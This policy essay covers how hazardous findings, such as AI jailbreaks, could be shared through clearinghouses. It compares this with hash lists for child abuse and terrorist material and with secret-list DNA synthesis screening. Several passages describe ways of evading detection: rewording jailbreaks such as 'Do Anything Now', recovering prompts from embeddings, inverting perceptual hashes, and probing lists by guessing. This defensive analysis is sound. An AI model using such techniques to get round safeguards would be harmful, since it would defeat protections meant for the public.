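Political pressure can affect a finding even if every technical official behaves well. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards, yet the Commerce Secretary restricted the model. Both institutes have also changed direction with their governments, each dropping "safety" from its name in 2025. A company that has quarrelled with the administration may reasonably fear that a report it volunteers will be used as evidence against it.

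Shane Barney, a former federal security official now at Keeper Security, made a milder version of this point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. He said companies had little detail about how the government would protect them if they reported flaws, and might not report the ones that had no fix yet. A clearinghouse can help most with these unfixed flaws. Barney wants the law to shield companies that report voluntarily.

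The 2015 information-sharing law already does some of this, and Wiley Rein notes that its protections extend to regulatory enforcement. A senior White House official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the law lapse.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from federal agencies, but its exemptions for classified material and confidential business information reduce the risk that dangerous findings would be released. A company's report about its own model would usually qualify as confidential business information. An independent researcher's report qualifies less clearly because the information is not her business secret, and she may have no lawyer to argue that it should be exempt.

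It would be better for an intermediary inside government to classify the expert's judgement on whether a weapon recipe works and keep the jailbreak itself confidential but unclassified. Classifying every jailbreak report would keep the reports from the public, but also from most of the engineers who could fix the flaw, because few people at AI companies have security clearances.

Foreign companies have their own reasons to avoid Gold Eagle. Microsoft restricts what it tells Chinese security firms out of concern that the information will reach China's Ministry of State Security, and a Chinese AI company could similarly worry that Gold Eagle would share its findings with the NSA. European companies might be less suspicious, but they would probably still prefer an intermediary that no single government controls. If a jailbreak works on both American and Chinese models, a purely American process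 would leave some of the vulnerable models unfixed.

### One rich target, and the European alternative

Every clearinghouse gathers in one place the flaws its members have not yet fixed. Moussouris called this a "juicy target" and asked why anyone would attack more than a thousand software projects separately if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Gold Eagle began taking in flaws before it had finished its system for distributing them without leaks. The Record reported that administrators were still creating that system on launch day.

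Suppose 1,000 projects each know of one unfixed flaw in their own software, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in this year. On average, attackers will steal ten flaws. If a clearinghouse holds a copy of all 1,000 and also has a 1% chance of a break-in, it adds another ten to the average, since the projects still have their own copies. But that second ten comes from a 1% chance of losing all 1,000 at once, and nobody could patch 1,000 programs in a week. The clearinghouse can afford better security than a volunteer can, but it will also attract more skilled attackers.

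The longer reports stay in the clearinghouse, the more flaws it holds. If 500 reports arrive each week and each stays for ten weeks, it holds about 5,000 at any time, compared with 1,000 if each stays for two weeks. The shortage of analysts at CERT/CC is therefore also a security problem, because every week of backlog makes the store more valuable to steal.

The European Union has created a comparable store by law. Its Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report product flaws that attackers are already using. Reports go through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes them to national response teams. In 2023 dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that this would give many government agencies access to a running list of unpatched flaws, and that some might use it for spying.

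The final law reduces that risk by having manufacturers report the details in stages. A manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning, which can be short. Within 72 hours it must describe the general nature of the flaw and of the attack. The full description is due only 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. National teams can also delay passing on a report for good security reasons. Someone who broke into the platform would therefore find only outlines of many flaws, and at least one attacker would already have discovered each of them.

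Gold Eagle carries more risk per flaw because it collects flaws that attackers may not know about and needs enough technical detail to confirm them. But it doesn't have to share each one with the authorities of up to 27 countries. The European approach suits its own purpose better than it would suit a jailbreak clearinghouse, because a national response team can start warning hospitals after reading a short outline, while nobody can test whether a jailbreak works on Quill without the prompt.

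A government clearinghouse for jailbreaks could still adopt the idea of holding less information. It could take the full prompt for a few days, test it on every company's model, and then delete its copy. It would keep only a reference number, a severity grade, and a list of the companies that had not yet fixed the problem. Each affected company would keep the prompt for its own retests, so an attacker who stole the clearinghouse's file would learn which models were weak but not how to exploit them.

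## Hash lists of child abuse and terrorist material

Child-protection organisations warn hundreds of companies about illegal images by sending them lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from the images. A social network can compute the hash of every picture its users upload and check it against the list, so it can recognise a known image of child sexual abuse without keeping a copy. If an intermediary could share hashes of jailbreaks in the same way, a leak from one of its members would reveal only the hashes.

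### From a report to a match

Two of the most important lists come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity. Both add an image only after a person has looked at it. According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, an assessor grades the severity of every image by eye, and a separate quality-assurance team reviews the grades. The IWF assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025, of which 317,101 were new.

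When an assessor classifies an image as criminal, IWF's software creates a hash and adds it to the list. IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* puts the total at 3,224,085 hashes and says that more than 200 members used IWF's services in 2025. Companies can also get many of these hashes from NCMEC. IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* announced that NCMEC's platform would carry all IWF hashes in PhotoDNA, a format developed by Microsoft. Technology companies also contribute hashes, and Google's *Transparency Report* counts those Google has contributed to NCMEC's database.

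The simplest kind of hash, an exact hash, matches only identical files. Changing one pixel of an image produces a completely different hash, as IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains. An exact hash almost never flags the wrong file, but it misses copies that someone has cropped or a messaging app has compressed.

A perceptual hash gives similar images similar codes. One basic version shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and calculates their average brightness. It then records a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each other square, making a 64-bit code. Compressing the picture hardly affects the brightness of such large squares, so only a few bits change.

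The platform counts how many bits differ between an uploaded image's hash and each hash on the list, and treats the two images as the same if few enough differ. It can then block the upload or ask a moderator to review it. American companies that find apparent child abuse material must report it to NCMEC, which passes the reports to the police. But *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of what 15 technology firms disclose about such material, points out that US law doesn't require them to search for it.

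Use of detection technology is voluntary and varies widely between platforms, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. Britain is stricter, and in November 2026 the regulator Ofcom extended hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. Cost is now less of a barrier for small platforms. UK Safer Internet Centre's *The Internet Watch Foundation reports record levels of child sexual abuse webpages* (2025) reported the launch of a tool that gives them IWF's list for free.

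Companies also use different hash formats, especially for video, and software cannot convert a hash from one format to another. In *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*, the Tech Coalition, an industry group, describes a project it began in 2022 with NCMEC, Meta and Google to deal with the problem. The only complete solution is to compute a new hash from the original video, so somebody has to keep the original.

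### Permission to hold the images

Possessing child abuse images is a crime for almost everyone, including most people who want to help. In the United States, Congress has made NCMEC the national clearinghouse for reports and limited its legal liability for handling them. In the UK, section 1B of the Protection of Children Act 1978 gives a defence to people who need to copy an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A memorandum between police and prosecutors recognises the IWF's role. The Online Safety Act 2023 extended the defence to Ofcom's staff and people assisting them.

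Very few organisations therefore keep the originals. Firms that make detection software can compute hashes in their own formats inside a secure environment at the IWF, without taking or storing any images. An AI clearinghouse could similarly let companies visit to test their safety classifiers on dangerous outputs. It would probably also want its permission to hold these outputs written into law, because a later government could withdraw a memorandum more easily.

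### How often do unrelated images match?

Suppose that hashes have 64 bits, and that for unrelated images each bit is as random as a coin toss. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible patterns of agreement and difference between two hashes, all equally likely. If the platform allows up to *d* differing bits, the chance that an unrelated pair matches is

P = [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, *d*)] / 2⁶⁴

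where C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 64. With *d* = 10, the sum in brackets is about 184 billion, which makes P about 1 in 100 million. That sounds safe, but the platform compares every upload with the whole list. With a million hashes on the list, about 1% of unrelated images would match at least one of them.

| Differing bits allowed | Chance that an unrelated pair matches | Wrong matches per billion unrelated images, with a million hashes on the list |
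|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 27 trillion | 37 |
| 8 | 1 in 3.6 billion | About 280,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | About 10 million |

Going from four bits to ten multiplies the wrong matches by about 270,000. A list as long as the IWF's would roughly triple every figure in the last column.

A platform can't just choose the strictest setting, because it would miss more altered copies. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) formally defines the false positive rate as the chance of flagging an image that looks like nothing on the list, and the false negative rate as the chance of missing an image that looks like something on it. Raising the threshold lowers the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate.

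Real systems differ from this calculation in both directions. Real photographs are not random. Many have a bright sky above darker ground, for example, so their hashes resemble each other more than random codes would. Apple's NeuralHash format has 96 bits. If its codes were random, the chance of finding even one identical pair among about 1.4 million ordinary photographs would be far less than one in a quadrillion. But *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on people's own devices, cites a researcher who found unrelated photographs with identical NeuralHash codes in ImageNet, a standard research collection of about that size.

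Some formats, however, use much longer codes. Facebook's PDQ has 256 bits, and random codes of that length would essentially never match at the thresholds companies use. In practice, most wrong matches will come from pictures with similar layouts, so a platform has to measure its error rate on real uploads. The formula is still useful for showing that an error rate that is tolerable for one pair can be intolerable for a million pairs.

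### Wrongly listed images

If the list contained an innocent picture, even a perfect matching system would wrongly flag it on every platform that used the list. In 2023 NCMEC hired an outside company to look for such errors. Concentrix (2024), which moderates content for large companies, reports that nine of its moderators checked all 538,922 images and videos on NCMEC's own list against the definition in federal law. Each item got two independent reviews.

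The moderators found 59 exceptions, or about one item in 9,100. Fifty-five did not meet the legal definition, including five cartoons. Two videos were too damaged to play, and in two cases the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 in less than five business days.

The audit was more independent than most. NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* quotes Concentrix's site director as saying that NCMEC did not intervene in the reviews or direct them. However, NCMEC trained the moderators on its own systems, had them work at its office, and hoped the results would persuade more companies to use the list.

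A bigger concern is how fast the moderators worked. Each had to do about 3,000 reviews a day to check 538,922 items twice in eight weeks. Concentrix says the moderators spent 40% to 65% of the working week looking at content, which in a 40-hour week allows four to six seconds per item, and most of the items were videos. That is long enough to recognise blatant abuse but not to judge whether somebody is 17 or 19, so the audit may have missed some doubtful cases. Still, the list would be over 99.8% correct even if it had ten times as many errors as the moderators found.

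An AI clearinghouse could commission the same kind of check. Outsiders would visit, check a sample of its jailbreaks and outputs, and publish the share they thought it had graded wrongly. The public would learn how reliable its grades were without seeing any hazardous material. But chemists would need far longer than six seconds per recipe, so they could check only a sample.

### Attacks on the codes

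In 2021 Apple announced it would use NeuralHash to check photographs on iPhones before they reached its iCloud storage. The plan put the hashing software on every customer's phone, where outsiders could study it. According to *Bugs in our Pockets*, anonymous programmers needed less than 48 hours after the code's publication to alter images so that their hashes matched those of chosen, different images. They also released a toolkit for making more.

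Someone could use such images to flood Apple with false alarms or to get an innocent person into trouble. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) describes how a government that controlled the scanning could spread altered pictures on social media and then see which users had downloaded them. The same study found that people could alter an image to avoid a NeuralHash match. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

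When moderators review matches, engineered collisions mainly waste their time, because a person can see immediately that the picture is harmless. Collisions are much more dangerous if the platform closes accounts or calls the police automatically. Running the software on the company's own servers also helps, because it makes the software harder for attackers to examine.

A stolen list of hashes can also reveal something about the images. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) trained AI models to turn hashes back into approximate pictures. The attack worked on PhotoDNA and, for the first time, on PDQ and NeuralHash. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) considers an attack without theft, in which a service provider tries to reconstruct its own customers' pictures from the hashes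 it collects.

This matters most to people who submit pictures of themselves. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people hash nude photographs of themselves taken when they were under 18, and participating platforms then look for matches. Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study* reports that NCMEC received more than 166,000 hashes this way in 2024. A rough reconstruction from a hash does much less harm than the photograph itself, but these people used the service because they did not want anyone to see the picture. List holders should therefore protect hashes as sensitive personal data, even though hashes are far safer to share than images.

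### Images that no list contains

A hash list can identify only material that somebody has already found. The British government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes how officers at the border can scan a phone for images in the Child Abuse Image Database, the police's collection of known material. The scan takes about 15 seconds and doesn't show the officer the pictures, but it can't detect new images that aren't in the database.

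AI widens this gap because offenders can produce new images whenever they want. According to the same factsheet, the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up 26,385% from 13 in 2024. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up 14%. The IWF found more AI images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

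These counts partly reflect where analysts looked. They are also small compared with a list of over three million hashes. Once an AI image is on the list, platforms can catch later copies of it, as with any other image. But if offenders generate new images instead of trading old ones, there will be fewer copies to catch. Platforms would then have to rely more on classifiers that judge unfamiliar images, and AI companies would have to stop their models from producing abuse images.

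### Authorised testing in the UK

A tester can only find out whether a model will produce child abuse images by asking it for one, and in the UK a tester who gets one may have committed a crime. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), David Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote that companies were legally blocked from such tests or faced serious legal risk, so they couldn't tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a fix had worked.

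The government's solution, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. These testers may test whether someone has built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and whether it could be used to do so. The minister can charge fees, attach conditions to an authorisation, and suspend or withdraw it. The regulations can also make it a crime to break the conditions.

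An earlier version of the bill was limited to child sexual abuse, but under the final version the defence can cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. It also covers written advice on how to abuse children, which a chatbot could produce.

When the government announced the plan in November 2025, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology firms and child safety charities would be able to test models before release. Some campaigners wanted the plan to go further. One weakness is that section 111 permits testing but doesn't require it, so a developer can choose not to apply if it would rather not know what its model can produce.

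PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes an expert group that will work out how to test safely. Its task includes protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal images, and supporting testers who might find the work distressing. An AI clearinghouse has the same first two tasks, though people who grade weapons recipes might find the work less distressing.

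Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but nobody can rely on the defence until a minister has made the regulations and authorised testers. As of early December, the government appears to have done neither. A company that tries to make its own model produce an abuse image therefore still takes the legal risk that Hanson described. The Act also creates a related offence of making or possessing an AI model adapted to create such images, but this is not yet in force, according to the official text.

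The Act doesn't protect people who test whether models will help with weapons. Another British law, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, makes it a crime to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A safety tester probably has such an excuse, but would have to rely on a court agreeing. The minister can add offences to the list in the new Act by regulation, and adding section 58 would let approved jailbreak testers know in advance that they were legally protected.

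### The counter-terrorism database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, uses the same technology for terrorist material, which is much harder to define than child abuse material. When a member finds terrorist material on its platform, it can add a hash to a shared database so that other members can look for copies. Each member decides under its own rules whether to remove what it finds.

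The database originally covered images and videos linked to groups on the United Nations sanctions list. This excluded the gunman who broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, because he belonged to no listed group. GIFCT then added a procedure for attacks whose perpetrators film or publicise them online. In 2021 it widened the rules again to cover attackers' manifestos and terrorist groups' branded publications.

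GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) counts 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in the database. Members activated the procedure for attacks seven times in 2024. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports 14 activations in 2025, but GIFCT also revised the procedure that year, so the increase may not mean that the number of such attacks doubled.

Critics worry most about errors that spread. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that joint databases can turn one company's decision into everyone's without making anyone accountable for it. An error can spread even within one company's matching system, as happened when Meta mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to an internal list of banned images. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reported that 215 people had appealed against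 the resulting removals and 98% of them had won. Yet Meta left the cartoon on the list until the Board took up the case. In a shared database, a similar mistake could affect people on many platforms, and a successful appeal to one company might not change the others' decisions.

Another objection is that the database covers material whose meaning depends on who posts it. A picture of child abuse is illegal whoever posts it, but a video of an execution may be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another, and both copies have the same hash. Human Rights Watch's *"Video Unavailable"* (2020) found that 11% of the social media posts cited as evidence in the organization's own reports had disappeared. That figure includes posts that their owners deleted and others that had nothing to do with GIFCT, so it is weak evidence about this database's effects. But it shows why researchers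 care when platforms remove violent videos automatically.

GIFCT's defenders point to how quickly attack videos spread. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them before anyone could see them. Moderators could not have reviewed that many copies individually. In GIFCT's *2025* (2025), Leslie Miller of YouTube, who sits on its board, credited the database with a "critical role" and said GIFCT's resources provide "tangible value". YouTube co-founded GIFCT, so this is a member's opinion of its own project. Small platforms may benefit more, since they rarely have staff who can recognise a terrorist group's logo or understand its language.

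GIFCT has tried to answer some of the criticism. It held workshops to get more members to label hashes and give feedback on them, which can help a company ignore hashes in categories that its own rules allow (GIFCT, 2024). GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes recommendations from START, a terrorism research consortium, on accuracy and transparency. GIFCT planned to carry them out during 2025. A 2023 assessment listed on VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database* calls hash-sharing an "important first step".

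However, GIFCT does not appear to have published an item-by-item audit like NCMEC's. Such an audit would be harder, because Concentrix could check each image against a statutory definition, while reasonable people disagree about what counts as terrorist material. An auditor could still check how often items meet GIFCT's own rules. The database is easiest to defend during an attack, when members need to stop copies of one known video within minutes. It is harder to defend as a general collection of extremist texts, where removal is less urgent and context matters more.

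A shared list of jailbreaks would fall between the two kinds of hash list. Most people agree that a chatbot should not explain how to make nerve gas, but companies disagree about how much chemistry or hacking it should teach. Labels would let each company choose which entries to use. A successful appeal would also have to correct the shared list, so that a user who proves one company wrong does not have to appeal again to the next.

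### Can a hash recognise a jailbreak?

An exact hash works on text as well as on images, but a small change defeats it in both cases. If a user replaces "costumes" with "outfits" in the Marlow prompt "List the costumes for the last scene of a stage version, character by character", the hash changes completely, although Marlow can interpret both versions equally well. Altering an image to avoid detection reduces its quality each time, but a jailbreak loses nothing if the new wording works, and a language model can produce a thousand new wordings in a few minutes.

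A text equivalent of a perceptual hash would have to capture meaning. AI developers already use such codes, called embeddings, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The two costume prompts would have almost the same embedding, so a company that received the embedding of one could recognise the other.

But the text of a prompt can be recovered from its embedding, a code that captures the prompt's meaning. John Morris and colleagues, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), trained a model to guess the text behind an embedding and repeatedly correct the guess by comparing its embedding with the original. The model recovered 92% of 32-token passages (about two dozen words) exactly. A picture reconstructed from a perceptual hash is only a blurred approximation, but a jailbreak recovered exactly from its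 embedding would still work. Sending embeddings of jailbreaks to a large group of companies would therefore be almost as risky as sending the jailbreaks themselves.

Blurring the embeddings would make them harder to reverse, but also worse at telling prompts apart. Even without blurring, the company would have to choose a threshold, as with images. Any threshold loose enough to catch most rewordings of the Marlow prompt would probably also catch the teacher's request for school play costumes. A classifier is better suited because it can learn which differences matter.

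Even exact hashes can reveal short prompts. An attacker with a stolen list could have a language model write millions of plausible questions about a pathogen, hash each one, and check for matches. A match would show him that experts considered the question dangerous. This would not work for a photograph or a 500-word jailbreak, because he would have to guess every pixel or word. Exact hashes are therefore reasonably safe for long jailbreaks but unsafe for lists of hazardous test questions.

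Hash lists would still be useful for spotting jailbreaks that people paste unchanged in front of their own questions, as they did with "Do Anything Now". A company could use matches to detect a known jailbreak and count the accounts that had tried it.

The question at the end of such a message varies, so a hash of the whole message would not match other versions. The company could instead hash every run of eight consecutive words. A 200-word jailbreak has 193 such runs. All of them stay the same when the user adds a new question, and at least 185 do if the user replaces one word. The Marlow prompt has only 14 words and seven runs, and replacing "scene" would change all seven. An attacker would also need to guess only eight words at a time, so the company should keep these hashes to itself.

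Hashes could also help with administration. A clearinghouse could use them to recognise when 50 people had submitted the same copied jailbreak, and send only one to its analysts. Two companies could compare lists of hashes to learn which long jailbreaks they both had, without showing each other the rest. If the clearinghouse marked each company's copy of a prompt, it could use hashes to look up the source of any copy that leaked word for word.

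These uses do not require recognising new wordings. For hazardous items that are short enough to guess, the intermediary would need to answer queries without handing out its list. Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem with the sequences of dangerous viruses, and some use an encrypted lookup against a secret list.

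## DNA synthesis screening against a secret list

A biologist who needs a gene can type its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. Nearly all such orders are for legitimate research, but in 2002 scientists used made-to-order DNA to build an infectious poliovirus. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) reports that DNA then cost over $10 per base pair, or letter, and that the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold. Many suppliers therefore screen orders for dangerous sequences. Baum and colleagues built SecureDNA, a service that lets suppliers do this without seeing the list of hazards or revealing what their customers ordered.

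### How a supplier checks an order

Most screening software compares the ordered DNA with large public databases and flags the order if the closest match comes from a pathogen or toxin on a control list. Governments write these lists. Battelle's *Who are the Organizations Behind Biosecurity Control Lists?* describes one source, the Australia Group, whose 43 members keep common lists of pathogens and toxins.

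Dangerous microbes share many harmless genes with safe ones, so a scientist at the supplier usually has to examine flagged orders, which is slow and expensive. *Safety by design* notes that DNA has become much cheaper to make but not to screen, which puts suppliers that screen at a disadvantage.

If the match looks real, the supplier checks the customer. US health department guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, recommends verifying every recipient of a dangerous sequence and recording each transfer. A 2024 US framework also told suppliers to report orders that might be illegitimate, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Suppliers will normally fill an order from a virologist at a registered laboratory, but they should refuse a stranger who can't explain what the DNA is for.

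Some suppliers ask the customer's biosafety officer whether the customer may work with the organism. SecureDNA can replace this conversation with a digital exemption. Suppose a laboratory is developing a bird flu vaccine for poultry. Its biosafety officer approves the strains it needs, and its members can then order DNA from those strains for delivery to the laboratory's registered address. Each order triggers a notice to the laboratory's head, the officer and the institution's lawyers. The exemption is much faster than a phone call, but it relies heavily on the officer. An officer who approves requests without reading them would give a whole laboratory access to DNA it has no reason to have.

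### Three ways to organise the screening

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) is a group of DNA suppliers that follow a common protocol for checking orders and customers. According to Battelle, IGSC members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

The Common Mechanism is free screening software from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler, 2024) presents it as an answer to the cost of building screening tools and the difficulty of using them in different countries. A supplier can follow the instructions in IBBIS's *commec* to download the program and its databases, then check orders on its own computers.

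| | IGSC | Common Mechanism | SecureDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | A shared protocol, which members carry out with their own choice of software | Software | An online service |
| Who runs it | DNA suppliers | IBBIS | A Swiss foundation |
| What is public | The protocol | The code and the hazard databases | The code, except the part that builds the hazard list |
| What is secret | Customers' orders and the members' shared pathogen database | Customers' orders | Customers' orders and the hazard list |
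| Shortest sequence checked | Depends on the member's software | 50 base pairs | 30 base pairs |

The three are not exactly rivals, because IBBIS belongs to the IGSC and a supplier could follow the IGSC's protocol with either of the other two.

### Two secrets at once

A customer's order may contain a trade secret, such as the design of a drug not yet patented. The list of hazards may also be sensitive. Sending the order to the list holder would expose the customer's design, while sending the list to every supplier would give hundreds of companies a copy that could leak.

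How much the second leak would matter depends on what is on the list. The names and genomes of most regulated pathogens are already public, and IBBIS evidently thinks it safe to publish its databases. Publishing a list also lets outsiders find mistakes in it and lets suppliers see why the software flagged an order.

Baum and colleagues worry about two other kinds of entry. One is a newly discovered virus that few people have recognised as a threat. Listing it publicly would tell everyone that experts consider it dangerous, which is Bostrom's attention hazard. The other is the set of altered versions of a known hazard that the screening would catch, since a complete list of these would also show which versions the screening would miss. The case for secrecy seems strong for both, but weak for the ordinary genome of a virus that governments have regulated for decades.

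Ordinary hashes would not protect the list, because someone with a stolen copy could guess the 30-letter DNA fragments, just as they could guess short prompts. SecureDNA prevents this by adding a secret key to the hash that neither the supplier nor the holder of the list is given.

### Oblivious matching with small numbers

SecureDNA first cuts an order into overlapping fragments of fixed length. A 100-letter order contains 71 fragments of 30 letters. A public formula then turns each fragment into a number called its code.

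Suppose a fragment's code is 4 and everyone does arithmetic modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The check has four steps.

1. The supplier picks a random exponent, 3, to disguise or "blind" the code. It calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and sends 18 to the key holders.
2. The key holders raise 18 to their secret exponent, 5. The result is 1,889,568, which leaves 3, and they send back 3.
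3. The supplier removes the blinding by raising 3 to the power of 4. The result is 81, which leaves 12.
4. The supplier sends 12 to the database server, which looks for 12 on the protected list.

The scientist who added this hazard to the list put its code through the same process, so its entry is 4⁵ = 1,024, which also leaves a remainder of 12. Because the two remainders match, the server signals the supplier to refuse the order.

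The blinding can be removed because every code in this example leaves a remainder of 1 when raised to the power of 11, so exponents repeat every 11 steps. Raising a code to the power of 3 and then 4 raises it to the power of 12, which has the same effect as the power of 1.

The key holders see only 18. Each of the ten usable codes in this example would give 18 with some blinding exponent, so the key holders learn nothing about which one the supplier started with. The supplier sees 3 and 12 but not the exponent 5. The operator of the database server sees 12 and can't work back to 4 without the key holders' help.

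With numbers this small, the supplier could find the secret exponent by trying all ten possibilities. A real system uses a far larger set of codes. Baum and colleagues suggest one whose size is a 76-digit number.

### Splitting the key

If a single party held the key, anyone who stole it could apply it to every plausible fragment and so work out the contents of both the orders and the list. SecureDNA therefore splits the key among several servers using Shamir secret sharing.

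In the example, the key is 5. Suppose any two of three servers should be able to do the calculation. The person setting up the system picks a random number, say 1, and gives each server 5 plus that number times the server's position. The first server gets 6, the second 7 and the third 8. These shares lie on a straight line that equals 5 at position zero. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but one share alone is consistent with every possible key.

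The servers can use the key without reassembling it. The key is the line's starting point, which is twice the first share minus the second, or 2 × 6 − 7 = 5. The first server raises 18 to twice its share and gets 18. The second raises 18 to minus its share, which is the same as the power of 4 here, and gets 4. The supplier multiplies the two answers to get 18 × 4 = 72, which leaves a remainder of 3, the same answer the single key holder returned.

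Baum and colleagues illustrate the full design with five servers, any three of which can answer. If each had an independent 1% chance of a break-in during some period, thieves would have about a one in 100,000 chance of getting three shares. The servers would also have to replace their shares at the end of the period, as SecureDNA's design requires, or thieves could collect them one at a time over several years. But independence is a strong assumption if all five servers run the same software.

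### What the design still leaks

The database operator can see the length of each order and possibly whether two customers ordered some of the same DNA. If an order matches, the operator also learns which group of protected entries it matched, but not what those entries represent.

A dishonest supplier could also use the screening results to learn what is on the list. Suppliers have to be told whether an order is dangerous, so one could submit sequences just to see which are flagged. Testing all of the roughly 1.15 billion billion possible 30-letter fragments would take nearly four million years at 300 billion a year, the volume that Baum and colleagues suggest for a very large supplier. Testing a few well-informed guesses is much easier. SecureDNA limits how many queries each supplier can make and looks for suspicious patterns of matches, which makes this kind of probing harder but can't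 rule it out.

The early version tested in 2024 was also limited to publicly known hazards. For these, SecureDNA tells the supplier exactly what matched, which helps the supplier explain to a customer why an order failed. The developers had not yet used the system for its most distinctive purpose, keeping hazards secret when the public does not already know about them.

Secrecy also doesn't guarantee correct answers. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found that weaknesses in the protocol kept the system from detecting changes to the database's responses within an encrypted connection. An ordinary engineering mistake elsewhere in the system can make an "accepted" result unreliable even if the mathematics of blinding is perfect.

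### How accurate is screening?

Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on more than 150,000 real genes and shorter pieces of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. These contained about 67 million base pairs, including 6 million that customers had used to store computer data. The system flagged 0.86% of the sequences as possible hazards. It would have refused 47% of those, or about 0.4% of the total, and let the other flagged sequences through with an alert.

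The researchers then investigated every match by hand. None of the data-storage DNA had matched, and every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so they reported no random false alarms. However, even a refusal that is correct about the DNA can delay a legitimate scientist. The developers also ran the test themselves. They say that in a separate test, the system detected every hazard in a set drawn from official control lists. But testing on real orders can't measure how many disguised hazards the system would miss, since presumably few or none of the customers were attackers.

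Exact matching helps explain the lack of random false alarms. If DNA were random and the list held a million 30-letter fragments, a supplier checking 300 billion fragments a year would see one accidental match about every four years. Perceptual hashes, which allow for small differences, would produce far more false matches with a list of that size. Real DNA isn't random, because harmless and dangerous organisms share genes, so SecureDNA removes any fragments also found in harmless organisms from its list.

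The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a more independent comparison. It built a set of dangerous and harmless sequences, removed the labels, and sent the set to the developers of several screening tools. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool detected more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all the sequences correctly. When the tools disagreed about a sequence, usually only one differed from the rest, often because it defined "dangerous" differently.

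These scores are good for a baseline test, but suppliers could still have a lot of work to do. If a tool wrongly flagged 3% of harmless orders and one order in 10,000 was dangerous, staff would examine about 300 harmless orders for each dangerous one. The baseline test also provides little evidence of how well the tools detect deliberately disguised sequences. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four tools whose developers had patched an AI-related weakness. Two of them reliably detected altered sequences from fragments as short as 50 letters.

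Tests and lists both go out of date. *Testing Sequence Screening*, a workshop report, described the two test sets that the IGSC gave new members as "significantly out of date". In 2023 six organisations, including two large DNA suppliers, built a prototype for a new shared test (*Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*). SecureDNA's central list is easier to keep current than downloadable databases, because its staff can add a hazard once to protect every supplier that uses the service, rather than each supplier having to install the update.

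Someone also has to test the suppliers. The American engineering-biology group EBRC (2025) said that IBBIS, SecureDNA and the research organisation MITRE were preparing to do this with NIST's data. IBBIS and SecureDNA have the expertise, but they would sometimes be grading suppliers that use a competing tool, so MITRE or NIST would be a better choice to settle disputed results.

### Suppliers that do not screen

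The IGSC's 80% share is a share of capacity, and a malicious customer needs only one careless supplier. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the others may screen without advertising it. Two of the paper's four authors work for IBBIS and SecureDNA, which want more suppliers to adopt screening. But a large share of capacity and a small fraction of suppliers are what one would expect if a few large companies make most of the world's synthetic DNA.

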